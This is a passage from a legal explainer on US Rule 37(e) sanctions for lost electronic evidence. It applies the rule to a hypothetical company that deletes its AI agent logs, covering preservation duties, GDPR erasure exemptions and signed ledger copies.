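If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log. Harsher measures require a finding that the party that lost the log intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, and even gross negligence is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against that party.

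Suppose A's US branch deletes its agent logs after 30 days. If it does so before anyone could expect a lawsuit, the rule doesn't apply. Once the applicant's lawyer writes to A, A has to suspend the deletion. It must also keep the secrets used in its hashes, because without them the log would still verify but no longer prove what it recorded. If the applicant then asked for erasure under the GDPR, A could rely on the exemption for legal claims, but not the one for legal obligations, which covers only duties under EU or member state law.

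A log head can help prove that A changed an entry after the lawyer's letter, but not that A meant to deprive the applicant of evidence. Her lawyers would need other evidence of intent, such as an email ordering the change or a record of who made it.

Oddly, the third condition means that a bilateral ledger can spare A a penalty under Rule 37(e), even if A deliberately destroyed its own copy of the record. If the background-check service still has a signed copy, the information isn't lost. The rule would also provide no penalty for the snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla, because an expert recovered it. A judge can still punish a party for disobeying a court order or for misconduct in the case, and the applicant can use the service's copy to prove her claim.
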